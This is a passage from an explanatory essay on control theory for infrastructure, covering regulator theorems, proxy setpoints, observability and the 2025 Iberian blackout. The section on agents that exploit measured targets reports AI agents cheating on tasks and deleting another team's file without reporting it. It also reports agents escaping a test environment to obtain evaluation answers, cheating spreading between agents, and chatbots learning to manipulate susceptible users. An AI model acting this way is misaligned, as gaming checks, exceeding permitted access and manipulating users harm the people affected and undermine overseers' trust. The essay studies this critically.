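*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that "model" means little here, since even a regulator that does the same thing in every state can qualify as one. It also repeats an example from Daniel Scholten's primer on the theorem: a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (177 °C) has very low entropy. One commenter objects that the theorem doesn't cover real thermostats, because they measure the outcome and not the disturbance. Conant and Ashby say it does apply to such error-driven control, but call the method "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. Most control loops in refineries and power grids are error-driven.

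John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the paper does not prove what its title claims, and proposed fixes. The original proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes how Wentworth dropped this assumption and replaced low entropy with high expected utility, which requires someone to rate how good each outcome is. If an hour with power is worth 1 and an hour without is worth 0, the dark town scores 0 and the other town scores 0.9, so the ranking reverses.

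The same post extends the entropy version to regulators with imperfect knowledge, and the discussion below it includes a reasonable defence of entropy. A thermostat could average 25 °C while the room's temperature varied between −25 and 75 °C. A better one would keep the temperature close to 25 °C. So low variation is often necessary for a good result, but it isn't sufficient.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of states, all of them good, that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently, though the beliefs may be trivial, as with a doorstop, which holds a door open without any changing internal state. They say that the observer decides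 which states count as good, so this is not a physical property of the system. For a power grid, someone could choose "frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz" or "no household without power for more than three hours", and the theorem would hold for either.

This explanation has the weakest evidence of the four for a direct influence on engineers. None of the grid rewards in the previous section contains an entropy term, and controllers with a setpoint penalise distance from a particular target. Ashby had also been more careful in 1956, when he required a good thermostat to keep the temperature within close limits and those limits to be the desired ones. The theorem may have helped make "well regulated" seem to mean "steady", but that is hard to test.

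### People as disturbances

Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose a grid faces 12 disturbances and its controller has 4 responses. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so the 4 responses can produce that outcome for at most 4 disturbances. The 12 disturbances therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes. Measured in bits, this minimum variety is log₂ 12 − log₂ 4 = 3.58 − 2 = 1.58, which is log₂ 3.

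Real systems often do better because they absorb some disturbances passively. *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term for this buffering. If a large reservoir or battery let each response give the same outcome for two disturbances, the minimum would drop from three outcomes to two. Three outcomes might also be fine if all are acceptable to the people affected, and would be a problem only for someone who insists on a single outcome.

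A controller needs 12 responses to hold a single outcome against 12 disturbances without buffering. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives two alternatives: accept lower standards, or find out that the disturbances are less varied than they look. If millions of people put the kettle on when a football match ends, operators can plan for one large surge instead of millions of separate events. British electricity demand jumped by about 2,800 megawatts when England's World Cup semi-final ended in July 1990.

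Ashby wrote about regularities that a regulator discovers, but a controller that can influence people could also create regularities. For a controller that regulates grid frequency, a customer turning on a heater is a disturbance. If customers behave in twelve patterns and the controller has only four responses, it can keep the outcome constant by limiting customers to four patterns.

Demand response does something like this openly. Customers agree to use less electricity, or use it later, when the grid is short of power, usually in return for money. Much of this is harmless or even beneficial. A driver who needs the car at 8 a.m. loses nothing if it charges at 3 a.m. instead of 6 p.m. the evening before, and the grid needs fewer power stations.

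However, people can consent without understanding what they are agreeing to. During hot weather in June 2021, some Texans found that a company had remotely raised the settings on their smart thermostats. They had enrolled in an energy-saving programme that offered entry into a prize draw, and some hadn't realised that it allowed the company to do this.

A reasonable test of a scheme for reducing electricity demand is whether people understand it, can override it at the time, and still have what they need. Pricing can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Suppose that when electricity reaches $1 per kilowatt-hour, one household turns off a 1.5-kilowatt pool pump and another turns off a 1.5-kilowatt heater in January. The operator sees a voluntary 3-kilowatt drop in demand, but the second household may be left cold. Paying people to cut back is gentler than charging them more, though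 it will also tempt the poorest households to give up heat. Either method is easier to defend if everyone first gets enough electricity for essentials at an ordinary price.

A learning system might narrow people's behaviour in ways nobody designed. Most research on this concerns recommender systems and chatbots, but it also applies to systems that control infrastructure, since in both cases the reward depends on how people respond and the system can change those people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a content recommender and found that the choice of training method affected how far it shifted its users' interests, even though its task was only to predict what they would click.

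In a later, more worrying experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The chatbots learned manipulative tactics. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. Manipulation this rare would barely change an average across all users.

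Both studies used simulated people, and the equivalent on a grid is hypothetical. But a controller that was rewarded for predictable demand and could set a separate price for each household would have an incentive to put the most pressure on households that change their demand most readily. Many of these would be the poorest households.

### When stability should come first

The best argument for stability as a goal is the harm that follows when it is lost. On 14 August 2003, line failures in Ohio spread into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that deaths in New York City rose by 28% during the blackout, about 90 more than usual. Ashby equated survival with stability, and for a power grid this is close to literally true. Lifts, water pumps and traffic lights all depend on the same supply, so nearly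 everything that people want from a grid requires it to stay up.

Stability is also the right goal for the fastest controllers. A generator's governor has seconds to respond, and information about which homes have babies in them would not improve its response. Slower controllers, and the people who supervise them, have time to take into account who is using the electricity.

Even deliberate power cuts can be the humane choice. The American and Canadian investigators of the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before one critical line failed might have prevented the cascade, which cut off more than 60,000 megawatts. A controller that put stability first would have been right to make the smaller cut. But the goal of stability determines only how much power to cut, roughly where, and how soon, not how to share the cuts among the people living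 there.

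## When does holding a setpoint serve the purpose behind it?

Holding a proxy steady often works well. A baker cannot measure the quality of a cake while it bakes, but usually gets a good one by keeping the oven at 200 °C for the time given in the recipe. Chemical engineers have worked out when this strategy succeeds and how large the loss is when it fails. Their theory covers any controller that holds one quantity steady for the sake of another, although their own plants are run for profit and their controllers are not AI systems.

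### What makes a good proxy

Skogestad calls the strategy self-optimizing control. It starts from a cost J, which sums up how badly a system is performing and depends on both the controller's actions and the disturbances. For any given disturbance, some action achieves the lowest possible cost, Jopt. The loss is the difference between the actual cost and this minimum:

L = J − Jopt

Control is self-optimizing if constant setpoints keep the loss acceptable without anyone recalculating them when conditions change. People have to decide what loss is acceptable. For a distillation column that earned about $4 a minute, Skogestad set the limit at 4 cents a minute, or roughly $20,000 a year.

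Loss arises when a disturbance moves the best value of the controlled variable away from its setpoint, or when errors in measurement and control keep the variable itself away from the setpoint. A good controlled variable therefore has a best value that hardly changes with disturbances, is easy to measure and control accurately, and responds strongly to the controller's actions. If a controller holds several variables, they should not be closely correlated.

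A variable that fails just one of these tests can be useless to control. In a mixture of three chemicals, for example, the fractions always add up to 1, so the best value of their sum never changes. But holding the sum at 1 achieves nothing, because no action can alter it.

Skogestad (2004), in *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control*, applies the same reasoning to a marathon runner who wants the shortest time. Constant speed is a poor choice on a hilly course. A constant heart rate is better because it makes the runner slow down on the climbs. A sprinter's problem is easier because the best effort over 100 metres is maximum effort. When the best operating point lies at a limit like this, a controller can hold the variable at the limit with no loss of performance.

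### Supply and need in one equation

Skogestad's simplest example has the cost J = (u − d)². Applied to infrastructure, u is the supply of some service and d is the need for it, both measured from their normal levels. The cost is 0 when supply equals need and positive otherwise. Need ranges from −1 to 1. The controller holds some variable at zero, and the sensor for that variable can be wrong by up to 1 in either direction.

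The simplest policy is to hold supply constant. If need rises to 1 while a sensor error leaves supply at −1, the gap is 2 and the loss is 4.

Now suppose a sensor reads 10u − 5d, where u is supply and d is need. Holding the reading at zero makes supply rise by half as much as need. When need is 1, supply rises to 0.5, and a sensor error can lower it by up to 0.1. The largest possible gap is therefore 0.6, and the worst loss is 0.36.

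The ideal variable to hold is the gap, u − d, because its best value is zero whatever the need. But if the only sensor that detects the gap reads 0.1(u − d), an error of 1 in the reading can leave a gap of 10 undetected, and the worst loss is 100.

| Variable held at zero | Response to one unit of supply | Variation in best value | Sensor error | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
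| 20u | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10u − 5d | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.1(u − d) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

For this cost function, the worst loss is the sum of the variation and sensor error columns, divided by the response column and then squared. For 10u − 5d, that is ((5 + 1) ÷ 10)² = 0.36.

Holding 20u is the same policy as holding u, but with a sensor twenty times as precise. The extra precision cuts the worst loss from 4 to 1.10. Even a perfect sensor could not bring it below 1, because the controller would still not respond to changes in need.

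So holding the right variable can work far worse than holding a proxy if the right variable is measured badly. A controller that adjusted the power supply according to a district's daily death count would have this problem. Deaths are close to what people care about, but the count varies from day to day mostly for reasons unrelated to electricity. If the error in the faint sensor fell from 1 to below 0.06, however, the gap would become the best of these variables to hold. In other systems, no combination of readings reveals the need at all, which is a problem of observability.

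### When the desired result is a bad setpoint

Even an accurate measurement of the result people want can be a poor controlled variable. In another of Skogestad's examples, a tank reactor converts chemical A into B, the product, and some of the B then turns into unwanted C. The controller can change only the amount of liquid in the tank. With too little liquid, much of the A leaves before reacting, and with too much, the B has time to become C. The share of B therefore peaks between these extremes, at 20% in normal conditions.

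Skogestad compared eight variables that the controller could hold constant, looking for an average loss below 0.5 percentage points of B. The obvious choice, holding B at 20%, fails if the share of A in the feed drops from 80% to 60%, because B then cannot exceed 15%. A controller with integral action would respond to the persistent error by adding more and more liquid, pass the point where B peaks, and convert ever more of the product into waste.

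Keeping the amount of liquid constant gave an average loss of only 0.18, even without measuring the product. Adjusting the liquid in proportion to the inflow lowered the average loss to 0.10.

These rankings applied to a feed of A and C, and almost reversed with a feed of A and B. The average loss from keeping the liquid in proportion to the inflow rose to 0.81, and the best policy was to hold the share of A constant. Skogestad concluded that engineers should calculate the loss for each candidate variable, because physical intuition is unreliable even for a plant this simple.

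The calculations also showed that the loss generally gives no warning before a setpoint becomes impossible to reach. A good record in ordinary conditions is therefore little help in judging how close a system is to the point where its proxy fails.

### Outside ordinary conditions

The supply example shows how a proxy can fail under an unusual disturbance. Holding 10u − 5d was the best policy for needs between −1 and 1, but if need rose to 20, supply would rise by only about 10 and the worst loss would be 102, slightly more than with the faint sensor.

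Grid frequency is a good controlled variable by Skogestad's criteria, as long as there is enough generation. Its best value is nearly the same in all weather, it is easy to measure, and small changes in generation move it. In normal operation, load shedding stays at its lower limit of zero, so the only way to correct the frequency is to adjust the generators.

In a severe shortage, generation reaches its upper limit and the operator has to start shedding load. The operator must then choose whom to disconnect, and frequency cannot guide this choice. Skogestad notes that controllers usually need different controlled variables, or at least different setpoints, when different limits start to bind. For a grid, one new variable could be how many hours each neighbourhood has been without power.

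A setpoint can serve its purpose better when it combines several measurements. In one example, a refinery blends gasoline to 98 octane from several streams, one of which varies between 95 and 97 octane. When that stream is at 95, the cheapest blend uses 0.26 kilograms per second of a second stream and 0.196 of a third. At 97, it uses 0.20 and 0.075. Both flows change, but the larger minus half the smaller is about 0.162 in both cases. A controller that holds this combination constant and keeps the finished gasoline at 98 octane will make the cheapest blend without measuring the varying stream's octane.

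With perfect sensors and small disturbances, holding the right combinations of measurements constant gives zero loss, provided there are as many independent measurements as actions and disturbances combined. That condition is demanding. A central bank has one main action, setting the interest rate, and usually tries to hold inflation steady. But oil prices, wars, technology and consumer mood all disturb the economy, so Skogestad doubts that holding inflation alone is always close to optimal. Real sensors also have errors, which act as further disturbances, so some loss always remains.

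### Optimising the cost itself

Designers can instead drop the proxy and have the controller minimise the cost directly. Economic model predictive control plans ahead as ordinary model predictive control does, but its objective is the actual cost of operation, such as the money spent on fuel minus the value of the product. Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller survey what is known about how such controllers behave in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*.

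A single controller that optimises the whole plant avoids the loss from a badly chosen setpoint, but it depends heavily on its model. In 2000 Skogestad thought that such a controller was unlikely to be used in practice, even with future computers, because an accurate model would cost too much. In their 2017 survey *Self-Optimizing Control*, Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala found that economic model predictive control had become popular with researchers but that industry still made little use of it. The model has to be accurate over every timescale from second-to-second regulation to long-term economics, and the controller needs good estimates of conditions that it often can't measure.

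### When steady operation is best

A controller that minimises cost holds the system steady only when that minimises cost, which depends on the system and the cost function. A condition called dissipativity describes the cases in which steady operation is best.

Let x be the state of the system, u the action, f(x, u) the next state and ℓ(x, u) the cost of one step. Let xₛ and uₛ be the state and action of the cheapest steady operation. The system is dissipative if there is some function λ of the state, never negative, such that for every permitted state and action

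λ(f(x, u)) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(xₛ, uₛ)

λ behaves like the balance of a savings account that has no overdraft. Whenever a step costs less than steady operation, the balance falls by at least the amount saved. It can rise only after a step that costs more than steady operation, and by no more than the extra cost. A controller can therefore beat steady operation for a while, but not for ever.

The proof sums the inequality over T steps. Everything on the left cancels except the final balance minus the initial one, which is at least −λ(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. The total extra cost is therefore also at least −λ(x₀). Dividing by T gives a lower bound on the average extra cost that approaches zero as T grows, so no strategy has a lower long-run average cost than the best steady state.

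Steady operation can be best even when a system is not dissipative. But Mueller, Angeli and Allgoewer (2015) proved in *On Necessity and Robustness of Dissipativity in Economic Model Predictive Control* that this cannot happen if the system meets a controllability condition. Roughly, the controller must be able to steer the system to the best steady state and away from it again.

Without dissipativity, a controller can do better by alternating between states than by holding the best steady state. Suppose the next state x⁺ equals the controller's action u, x and u must both lie between −1 and 1, and each step has a cost of x·u. In a steady state, u equals x and the cost is x², so the best steady state is x = 0, with a cost of 0. If the controller instead alternates between 1 and −1, x and u always have opposite signs and every step has a cost of −1. Dissipativity would require both λ(−1) −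 λ(1) ≤ −1 and λ(1) − λ(−1) ≤ −1, but adding these gives 0 ≤ −2, which is impossible.

Designers can make steadiness optimal by adding a penalty on control effort, 1.5u², to the cost function. Alternating then has a cost of 0.5 per step, while resting at zero still has a cost of 0. The condition now holds, with λ = x²/2, so the best strategy is to rest at zero. Under the original cost function, this strategy gives up a gain of 1 at every step.

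Faulwasser and colleagues give a more realistic case, a simulated chemical reactor whose best steady state yields 0.0846 units of product on average. Varying the heat in a repeating cycle yields 0.0954, about 13% more. Their economic controller kept varying the heat even though each of its plans had to end at the best steady state. When they added a penalty for moving the heat input away from its steady value, the reactor settled and the extra product was lost. There can be good reasons for this penalty, such as wear on equipment or the difficulty of supervising a plant that never settles, but designers should be able to say what benefit justifies the lost product.

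Sharing out power cuts can have a similar structure. Suppose that for ten hours a grid can supply only one of two neighbourhoods, and that the harm from each outage is the square of its length in hours. Cutting off one neighbourhood for all ten hours causes 10² = 100 units of harm. Alternating between them every hour causes ten one-hour outages, for a total of 10 units. The grid's frequency could be equally steady in both cases.

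Müller, Grüne and Allgöwer's *On the role of dissipativity in economic model predictive control* extends the theory to cycles by treating each full cycle as a single step. The same inequality then shows when a repeating pattern is best. For the two neighbourhoods, a useful regular pattern might be that power returns to each every second hour.

When steady operation is best, as it is in many systems, nobody has to impose it. Economic model predictive control tends to bring a system to its best steady state if the inequality holds with a margin whenever the system is away from that state. Faulwasser and colleagues show that a long enough planning horizon brings the system as close to that state as desired, even if nobody has calculated the state in advance. The proof requires that the controller can reach the state quickly enough and that its model matches the real system exactly, which no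 model of a city's electricity use does.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Self-optimizing control routinely turns measures into targets, and this often works, partly because the controllers hold a variable at a moderate value instead of pushing it as far as it will go. Skogestad makes this point about the performance indicators that companies use, such as accidents, energy use or number of employees per unit of production. Managers who made all of these as low as possible would overspend on whatever the indicators measure. Skogestad suggests finding a suitable value by comparison with other successful businesses, and holding the indicator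 there.

The other reason is that simple controllers have few actions. A thermostat that can only turn a heater up or down can raise its sensor reading only by warming the air. But suppose the hallway thermostat from earlier could also switch on the lamp under its sensor, and its reward favoured low error and low energy use. A lamp of a few dozen watts might hold the reading at 20 °C using a fraction of the heater's energy. A good enough learning algorithm would learn to use the lamp instead of the heater, leaving the house cold.

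A heater with the same sensor and setpoint worked well as long as it could not use the lamp. A proxy that engineers tested with a weak controller may therefore fail with a stronger one, even in ordinary weather. Economic model predictive control can fail in the same way if its cost function depends on a reading that the controller can influence.

### Agents that exploit measured targets

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on computers, now provide plenty of evidence of this. Researchers call it reward hacking when these agents game a specification (e.g. Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*).

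The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The range among Google's models suggests that capability does not inevitably lead to heavy cheating, and that developers can do a great deal to reduce it.

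Faisal describes a case similar to infrastructure control. An agent tasked with freeing space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report. Free space, the measured quantity, went up, but the storage became less useful to the people who shared it.

Other tests gave similar results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of text while following set rules. All five models tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment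 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Whether an agent cheats to meet a target can depend on how the target is described and what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. If several agents ran a supply chain or a grid together, an exploit could spread in the same way, and catching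 it once might not be enough to stop it.

None of these agents was running infrastructure, and the learned grid controllers in published research have far fewer opportunities to cheat. A controller that can only switch lines, for example, cannot edit its own score. The evidence is more relevant to language-model agents that write reward functions for grid controllers or that might operate control-room software. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of tasks, such an agent would cheat about once every five days if it received one task an hour.

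### Both theories need a cost to start from

Self-optimizing control and economic model predictive control both assume that the cost J is known. This is reasonable for a chemical plant, because most of J can be calculated from prices. In Skogestad's distillation example, the main product sold for $20 per kilomole and heat had a fixed price per unit. But there is no market price for the harm that a night without heating does to someone who is ill.

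The loss leaves out anything that the designers' cost function J leaves out, so a controller can have zero loss and still do serious harm. Optimising J directly doesn't prevent this, and may make the harm worse if it finds ways to lower J that a constant setpoint would have ruled out.

Even a well-chosen controlled variable does not correct for a change in what people value. Skogestad explains that price changes affect the calculation of the setpoints but not the measurements, so the controller cannot respond to them by itself. Somebody has to change the setpoint, and sometimes the controlled variable too.

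In the supply example, J = (u − d)² assigns the same loss to a shortage as to a surplus of the same size. Suppose people decide that a shortage is ten times as bad. Holding 10u − 5d at zero now has a worst loss of 3.6 instead of 0.36. Raising the setpoint to about 3.1 cuts this to 0.83, because supply then runs a little above its previous level, which reduces shortages. The change depends on people's judgement of how much worse a shortage is than a surplus. The sensor's readings would not prompt it, since supply and need are the same as before.

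## What happens in the variables the controller cannot see?

Some quantities have no effect on a controller's measurements, so they can get steadily worse while the controller keeps the variable it controls on target. Control theory has an exact test for when this can happen. The test applies to AI controllers as well as thermostats, because it depends on what information the measurements contain, not on how the controller uses them.

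### A gap between two districts

Suppose a controller supplies electricity to two districts, East and West. It measures only the total supply, s, which it has to keep at 20 units. In each step half of the existing supply lapses and the controller adds an amount u, so next step's total is

s⁺ = 0.5s + u

Adding 10 units per step holds the total at exactly 20. The gap g, which is East's supply minus West's, follows a separate rule:

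g⁺ = 1.2g

The gap grows by 20% per step, perhaps because businesses move to the better-served district and the utility then repairs that district's lines first. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Total | Gap | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.2 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| 15 | 20 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 2.3 |

After ten steps, West has lost more than a quarter of its supply, but the controller has recorded zero error at every step. West would have no supply left two steps after the last row.

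### The rank test

A system is observable if someone who knows the controller's actions can work out the starting state from a finite run of measurements, whatever that state was. This is the definition in Texas A&M's *Structure of LTI Systems II*, a set of lecture notes. To test for it, engineers write the system as

x⁺ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where x lists the state variables, y is the measurement, and A, B and C are matrices. In the two-district example x is (s, g). A has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1.2), B is the column (1, 0), and C is the row (1, 0), because the only meter reads the total.

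After the controller subtracts the effects of its own actions, the successive readings are Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. Two starting states are indistinguishable if all of these readings agree. With n state variables, comparing the first n readings is enough. *Advanced Control Systems* (Hogg, 2025) explains that, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every later row is a combination of the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. Course notes from MIT (2010) show that the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking these rows has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent.

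For the two districts, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.5, 0). CA is half of C, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2, and the test fails. Because the second entry is zero in both rows, the gap never contributes to any reading.

A more sophisticated controller would not help. If one copy of the system starts with a gap of 1 and another with a gap of −1, the meter reads 20 at every step in both. Any controller, whether a simple rule or a neural network with perfect memory, receives the same readings in both copies and so behaves the same way. But West is losing supply in one copy and East in the other, so no single course of action is right for both.

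Without measuring the gap, the controller could still calculate it at any later time if it were given the starting value, 1, and the growth rate, 20% per step. But an error in the starting value would grow at the same rate, from 0.1 to 0.62 in ten steps, and the controller could not detect it from its readings.

Another measurement is more dependable. East's supply is half the sum of the total and the gap, so for a meter in East alone C is (0.5, 0.5) and CA is (0.25, 0.6). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. In the example this meter would read 10.5 and then 10.6. After subtracting the 5 units that its own action added to the second reading, the controller can solve

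0.5s + 0.5g = 10.5
0.25s + 0.6g = 5.6

and get s = 20 and g = 1. One meter in one district reveals everything, provided that the controller's model of the system is right.

### Motion behind a steady output

A system's zero dynamics are the motion that continues inside it while a controller holds its output exactly on target. The name comes from setting the output to zero, but *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control* (2018) notes that the output can be held at any constant value. *Output-input stability and minimum-phase nonlinear systems* credits the concept to Byrnes and Isidori.

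The zero dynamics of the two districts are g⁺ = 1.2g. *Model Predictive Regulation* (2013) gives the stability condition for a linear system that moves in steps: the zero dynamics are stable if all their eigenvalues lie strictly inside the unit circle. With one hidden variable, this means that its multiplier is between −1 and 1. If the multiplier here were 0.8 instead of 1.2, a gap of 1 would shrink to 0.11 in ten steps, so nobody would need to measure it.

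Many control methods assume that the zero dynamics are stable, because otherwise the internal state may grow without limit while the output looks normal. *Data-Based Analysis of Relative Degree and Zero Dynamics in Linear Systems* (2026) presents a way to check this assumption from recorded inputs and outputs when engineers lack a full model. But records of the total and of the controller's actions could not reveal the gap between East and West, because the gap affects neither.

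Unstable zero dynamics can also occur in an observable system. Suppose East's lines waste more power than West's, so each unit of gap takes 0.1 off the next total:

s⁺ = 0.5s − 0.1g + u

The rows are now (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.1), and the rank is 2. A controller that holds the total at exactly 20 has to add 10.1 units at first and 10.6 after ten steps. This increase in the controller's commands reveals the growing gap, even though the total does not change. Similarly, the occupant of Ashby's air-conditioned room could not infer the weather from the indoor temperature, but could have learned something about it from the electricity bill.

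Infrastructure models have this kind of hidden motion too. *Structural Analysis and Control of a Model of Two-site Electricity and Heat Supply* (2018) examines a system whose internal variables include an average pressure. When both outputs are at their setpoints, the internal variables have no isolated state to return to, so a disturbance could permanently change the pressure without changing either output. Similarly, a climate intervention could hold the mean temperature steady while greenhouse gases kept accumulating and their warming effect stayed masked.

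### Unmeasured, unvalued or out of reach

A controller can neglect something that people need for three different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

The variable may be **unmeasured**, like the gap in the original example. Similarly, some Texas gas facilities lost power in 2021 because nobody had identified them as critical. Better information would fix this kind of problem.

A variable may be **measured but absent from the objective**. If the controller has a meter in each district and a switch that moves supply between them, but its cost function is still (s − 20)², a gap of 15 adds nothing to the cost, so the controller has no reason to use the switch. Many of the simulated grid agents described earlier are in this position, since they can observe demand but receive the same reward whoever goes without power. Changing this would require a term for the gap in the cost function,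 such as 0.1g², rather than more sensors.

A variable may also be **measured but not controllable**, as when the controller has both meters but no switch. Chen's *Controllability and Observability* gives a rank test that mirrors the one for observability, requiring the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B to have rank n. Here the columns are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the rank is only 1, and the controller cannot slow West's decline even though it records it exactly.

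The controllability test is lenient because it ignores delays and limits on the size of an action. A pump that takes ten minutes to start passes the test but is useless against a flood that arrives in one minute.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. The controllers were human operators, the regulators on generators, and inverters and relays that followed fixed rules; AI did not cause the blackout. In March 2026 ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel. The panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), call it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever to result from overvoltage.

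Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies by location. It depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce more reactive power than they absorb (Bialek 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

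In the half hour before the collapse, operators dealt with two episodes in which power oscillated across the grid. Bialek attributes one to a malfunction in a solar plant's controls. The other was a familiar oscillation between Iberia and eastern Europe. The operators cut exports to France and reconnected transmission lines, and the oscillations died down. But these measures also reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

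Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* sets out what the panel found about the last minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltages climb |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects |
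| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that the 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, so their protective relays disconnected them, and the voltage rose again.

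Operators could see the voltage on the transmission lines, and Bialek says its rise was not unexpected. They also had shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but they had switched some off when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to decide on each reconnection and carry it out manually, which the panel judged too slow for the final 38 seconds.

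The operators lacked many other measurements. At the Granada transformer, the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. The relevant voltage was on the other side, where the transformer's fixed setting made it higher relative to its normal level. Albustami and Taha note that control rooms often don't measure the voltage that a plant's relay responds to. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time view of the difference between the reactive power the system required from generators and the amount they supplied. Local network companies had no production data for generators below 1 megawatt, mostly rooftop solar. Some of these small systems disconnected as the voltage rose, which increased the demand on the main grid.

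Even the investigators could not recover all of this information afterwards, and the cause of many of the disconnections remains unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that the owners of several plants had no fault records to give them.

Some of the official measures were also too coarse to detect the problem. Spain paid conventional power stations to help control voltage, and counted an hour's service as delivered if at least 9 of 12 samples met the requirement. The rule did not specify how fast a station had to respond. Several stations fell short of the requirement that morning, although the panel did not rule on whether they had broken their obligations. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. The overvoltage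 that caused Spain's blackout lasted 16 seconds, according to the section of the report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a post on a Spanish blog, so it did not count as a violation.

Load shedding responded to falling frequency, as its designers intended. But disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, and on 28 April this raised the voltage further and tripped more generators.

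In the panel's simulations, Iberia still fell out of step even with much more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, according to passages quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). This contradicts the many commentators who blamed a lack of inertia. On renewables, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, Damián Cortinas, said that "the problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control", as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple factors*. That is fair, but renewable plants played a part, because they could have helped to hold the voltage down and Spanish rules did not require them to. Portugal's rules do, and no generator there disconnected until the Spanish cascade was well under way. UKERC adds that the Spanish operator had already spotted the weakness in Spain's rules and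 was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

The blackout happened mainly because operators could measure a variable but could not control it in time. Variables they did not measure made it worse, above all the voltages at the plants' relays and the output of rooftop solar. At the renewable plants, a measured variable was also missing from the objective. Their relays monitored the voltage to decide when to disconnect them, but the rule that set their reactive power did not use it.

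Some evidence suggests that the renewable plants' lack of response to voltage mattered more than the central operator's lack of information. Albustami and Taha reproduced the cascade on a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes. When they let the plants adjust their reactive power to the local voltage, no plant tripped, even though the operator had no more information than before. The simulated voltages rose more slowly than the real ones, so this result is only suggestive.

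### Sensors and privacy

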